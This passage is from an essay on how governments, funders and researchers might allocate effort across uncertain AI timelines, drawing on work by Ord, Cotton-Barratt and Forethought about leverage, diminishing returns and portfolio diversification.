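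Defenders of maximin have a partial reply. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider states where every possible payoff is lower than every possible payoff elsewhere. They show that a planner can ignore such states, apply maximin to the rest and still satisfy the conditions Milnor used to justify the rule. The government could then choose Halt again, as long as it thought Proceed's 0 in the short-hard column was at least slightly better than collapse.

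A hopeless future drops out of an expected-value comparison only if every option has exactly the same payoff there. Suppose the government gives the hopeless state a credence of 0.9, and Proceed is worth 1 point there because people enjoy a few richer years first. With credences of 0.6 and 0.3 for the rest, Proceed then scores 7.7 and Build 7.3, so that one point changes the choice from Build to Proceed.

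### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

Few people think every short-timeline future is hopeless, so the practical question is how much effort to put into preparing for each possible date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should consider a wide spread of dates rather than adopt either short or long timelines. Experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves.

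Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, whom people usually associate with short timelines. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median year was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo's November forecast put more weight on early dates but still left a large chance of a later one.

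Ord's own median is 2038, and the middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. His forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two forecasts differ partly because they are about different events.

A minister who hears that experts find many dates credible might pick whichever is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since the uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun.

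Ord thinks most governments, academics and civil society groups should *hedge* toward early arrival, giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for those futures. But he suspects that AI safety specialists already do this, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

One reader disagreed about the specialists, arguing that much of their research on problems other than alignment assumes long timelines, and that hardly any of it explains how those problems would be solved if AI came soon.

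### Work that takes years to pay off

Some of the most valuable projects start slowly. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples after they had succeeded, so they show how large the gains can be but not how often such projects succeed.

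A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, for fear that AI would arrive too soon. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if time were no concern. Before that discount, the book would need to be only 1.25 times as valuable as work with an immediate effect to be worth writing.

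This calculation gives work the same leverage in every future. If work done before an early arrival has three times the leverage of work done before a late one, the one-in-five chance of an early arrival carries about 43% of the total weight. The book then keeps only 57% of its value, so it has to be 1.75 times as good as the alternative to break even. Ord accepts that neglected early work deserves extra weight, and says this effect is sometimes larger than the chance of being too late. Even so, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their next best.

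Long timelines also change what kind of work is useful. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may have much stronger views about AI. A plan built around today's companies and officials could be useless by then, and some policies that look impossible now might be easy.

### How much more an early year might matter

*Timelines to what?* applies leverage to a career choice. Someone could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or spend two years on a master's degree and then be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, since seven years of work at the normal rate achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times that rate.

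The essay replaces that single date with estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed roughly the figures in the first row. The essay then multiplies those figures by a guess at leverage and rescales the results so they sum to 100%.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of important decisions** | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
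| **Leverage multiplier** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Share after leverage** | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

In the first row, the student misses 15 points of importance while studying and gains 18 (40% of the next 45), so the degree is worth it. After the leverage adjustment, the student misses 44 points and gains about 17, so the degree is no longer worth it.

The multipliers are crude and, according to the essay, could be totally wrong. They come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But the job is still the better choice with a multiplier well below 3. If the years from 2029 to 2036 keep a multiplier of 1, anything above 1.2 for the years before 2029 is enough.

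There are two main arguments that work has more leverage if AI arrives soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each of them matters more. They can also target their work more precisely, because they probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will be involved.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) had turned the first argument into a model that assumes each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. If a problem will eventually get ten times as much work, an extra month on it does a tenth as much good.

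Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra month of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as a month on the later one.

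A second model reversed the result. It assumed that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to the work done so far makes the total 1% higher from then on. In this model, work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and recommended separate efforts for early and late arrival rather than a single strategy for both. The inputs were very uncertain. Combining colleagues' lowest estimates for the first model makes early work 0.12 times as valuable as later work, and combining their highest makes it 153 times as valuable. As far as the paper shows, nobody held either combination of views, but the range is far too wide to support any exact division of money.

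### Which problem and which resources

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, accounts for the value of a future without an AI takeover, which simple comparisons leave out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, so the gain is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of that future.

The note gives each author's estimate of that value if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both estimates are highest for 2035, at about 30% to 50% above 2027. A very fast transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while a later one would give authoritarian governments more influence. So a researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it there by more than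 roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once plausibly meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before 2028, with so little time to train people or start organisations. For work on improving a future without a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045, when a takeover is less likely to wipe out the gains.

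The authors say that if they had made the same estimates on another day, they could easily have put the highest value on 2027. Their distinction between kinds of work is more useful than their numbers. A safety researcher and a large foundation could agree on every probability and still have good reason to prepare for different dates.

### Whether work for one future helps in another

A reply to Ord's essay argues that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because the work remains useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines helps much less if AI comes soon. A group that writes emergency plans for 2028 can revise them in 2030, but a student halfway through a doctorate may have little to offer if AI arrives in 2028.

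If emergency work in the foundation's example also adds 1 point under long timelines, its expected gain rises from 2.0 to 2.8. It then beats field-building when the credence in short timelines is above about 9%, rather than 17%.

Forethought agrees that work for short timelines can build a research community that later turns to other problems. But it warns that some work for long timelines has to start early. Politicians who start in state office need years to reach more influential posts, and an AI safety community in China would take a long time to grow. A funder who deals with a new emergency every year may never support either kind of work.

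Work aimed at long timelines can also transfer to short ones. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research programme to AI systems once those systems can do research. The human work would help by giving the AI a direction, so that people relied less on its judgement. If field-building of this kind added 4 points under short timelines, its expected gain would be 2.4, more than emergency work without transfer but less than emergency work with it. The argument depends on there being a period when AI is good enough to do the research and people can still trust or check the results.

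Work aimed at short timelines can also do harm if timelines are long. A critic of the reply pointed out that AI companies justify building frontier models by saying that powerful AI is coming soon and that careful developers should be in the lead. If timelines would otherwise be long, building those models could make the danger arrive sooner. Ord and Cotton-Barratt share Clark's worry that warnings will lose credibility if the danger doesn't appear when predicted.

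### One person's bet and a community's portfolio

When returns diminish, a planner who maximizes expected value has a reason to spread money across scenarios. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If that is right and each problem would be equally valuable to solve, a planner with a credence of 0.2 in short timelines does best by putting a fifth of the money into preparing for them. At that point, an extra dollar has the same expected gain whether it goes to preparing for short timelines or for longer ones.

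"All the money" includes what other people will spend later. If a foundation has $100 million and nobody else will spend anything on either problem, it should put $20 million into short timelines. If governments will add $200 million to the long-timeline problem in the 2030s, the foundation should put $60 million into short timelines. If they will add $400 million, it should spend everything on short timelines. Combined spending is then still split 20 to 80, even though the foundation's own budget looks like a reckless bet.

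A related choice is how fast to spend, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models for several timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule does at least 39% better than spending at a constant rate. With a median of 2050 and hard alignment, the lower bound on the improvement is under 2%. Schedules that work well across many cases also favour faster spending, so robust planning and expected value agree here. The model assumes that diminishing returns stay the same over time, but new researchers or AI assistants could change how much a dollar buys.

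Individuals have less reason to spread their effort than the community does. One person's work adds so little to the total that its returns hardly diminish over a career, and half a doctorate plus half an emergency plan may be worth very little. If the community's money and staff are already divided well, each person can do what they are best at. A skilled tester can plan for 2028 and a teacher for 2040 while the community stays prepared for both.

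This requires people to know what others are doing. Suppose 20 out of 100 specialists work on short timelines when the best number is 40. Each of the other 80 would be right that one more person would do more good on short timelines, but if all 80 move, nobody is left to prepare for a late arrival. Ord acknowledges that the full portfolio is hard to see, which may be why people who agree on timelines still disagree about where the next person should go.

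A community can't diversify every decision in this way. Some specialists can train students while others prepare for an emergency, but a country can't halt frontier development and also let it proceed at full pace. One group's project, such as releasing a powerful open model, can also remove options that another group was counting on.

### Planning only for futures in which the plan works

Leverage weighting can become an excuse for wishful thinking. Someone whose plan works only if alignment is easy might say that everyone is doomed otherwise, so they may as well assume it is easy. In the AI table, the government most worried about hard alignment, with credences of 0.8 in both short timelines and hard alignment, chose Halt. If it became so pessimistic that it considered hard alignment hopeless and set every payoff in the two hard-alignment columns to 0, it would switch to Proceed, the strategy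 an optimist would choose. Proceed would then score 19.6 against Build's 17.4.

A future has no leverage only if all available strategies do equally well there, so the failure of one favoured plan does not make it hopeless. In the short-hard column, Build is worth only 5 points, but Sprint is worth 30 and Halt 45. A planner attached to one strategy is badly placed to judge whether others would do better.

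*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies to Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity's chances are very poor and worries that people who find reality unbearable will retreat into comfortable but improbable assumptions. The essay recommends acting like a card player who is losing badly, looks for the draws that could still win (the "outs") and plays for one of them. It distinguishes this from wishful thinking on the grounds that any successful plan may need several unlikely things to go right, and a person can reasonably work on one without pretending the others are likely.

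Readers replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas someone working on AI doesn't know all the ways things could go well and may ruin some of them while pursuing the one they have thought of. One reader added that if the situation might be less bad than it looks, sensible general play is usually better than a desperate gamble.

Keeping the probabilities in the calculation prevents the worst errors. Suppose a plan would gain 100 points but needs three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is 2.7%, so the expected gain is 2.7 points. A plan that gains only 10 points but needs just one of the assumptions has an expected gain of 3. The planner also has to count harm in the futures they would rather ignore. A plan that gains 50 points in a 5% future and loses 4 in all the others has an expected loss of 1.3.

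### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

Better timeline estimates would help, but people could agree on those and still disagree about transfer, or how much work aimed at one timeline helps under the other. In the foundation's example, if emergency work adds nothing under long timelines, field-building has to add more than 2 points under short ones to overtake it. If emergency work adds 1 point under long timelines, field-building has to add more than 6. Researchers could study both directions of transfer now.

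Researchers could test whether urgent work lasts by taking safety methods that developers built in a hurry for one generation of models and trying them on the next two. The results would help in deciding when to do safety research, as well as in giving career advice. In Gan's model, the advantage of early safety research depends on how much of its protection carries over to later models. Later research may be more productive and has less time to go out of date, but it leaves the earlier models unprotected.

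Researchers could test whether slow research programmes are useful before they are finished. They could give AI agents the same safety problem with and without an unfinished human research programme, and have experts judge the results without knowing which agents had received it. If the programme made little difference, the argument for handing incomplete work to AI would be much weaker.

Funders could learn about diminishing returns by comparing the weakest grants they made with the strongest proposals they turned down. They would have to fund some of the rejected projects, preferably chosen at random. If the two groups do about equally well, more money would still buy useful work. If the rejected projects do far worse, that area may be short of people or ideas, and another million dollars might do more elsewhere. Funders could make this comparison separately for projects that produce results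 within two years and projects that take ten, though they would have to wait a decade for the second set of results. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise funders to support research that reduces the uncertainties on which decisions depend.

A shared record of who is preparing for which dates would be cheaper and quicker. A foundation could use it to estimate how much work each future already gets, which in Cotton-Barratt's first model matters as much as how likely that future is. The record wouldn't show how much governments will spend in the 2030s, though, and in the $100 million example, changing that figure alone raised the short-timeline share from a fifth of the budget to all of it.
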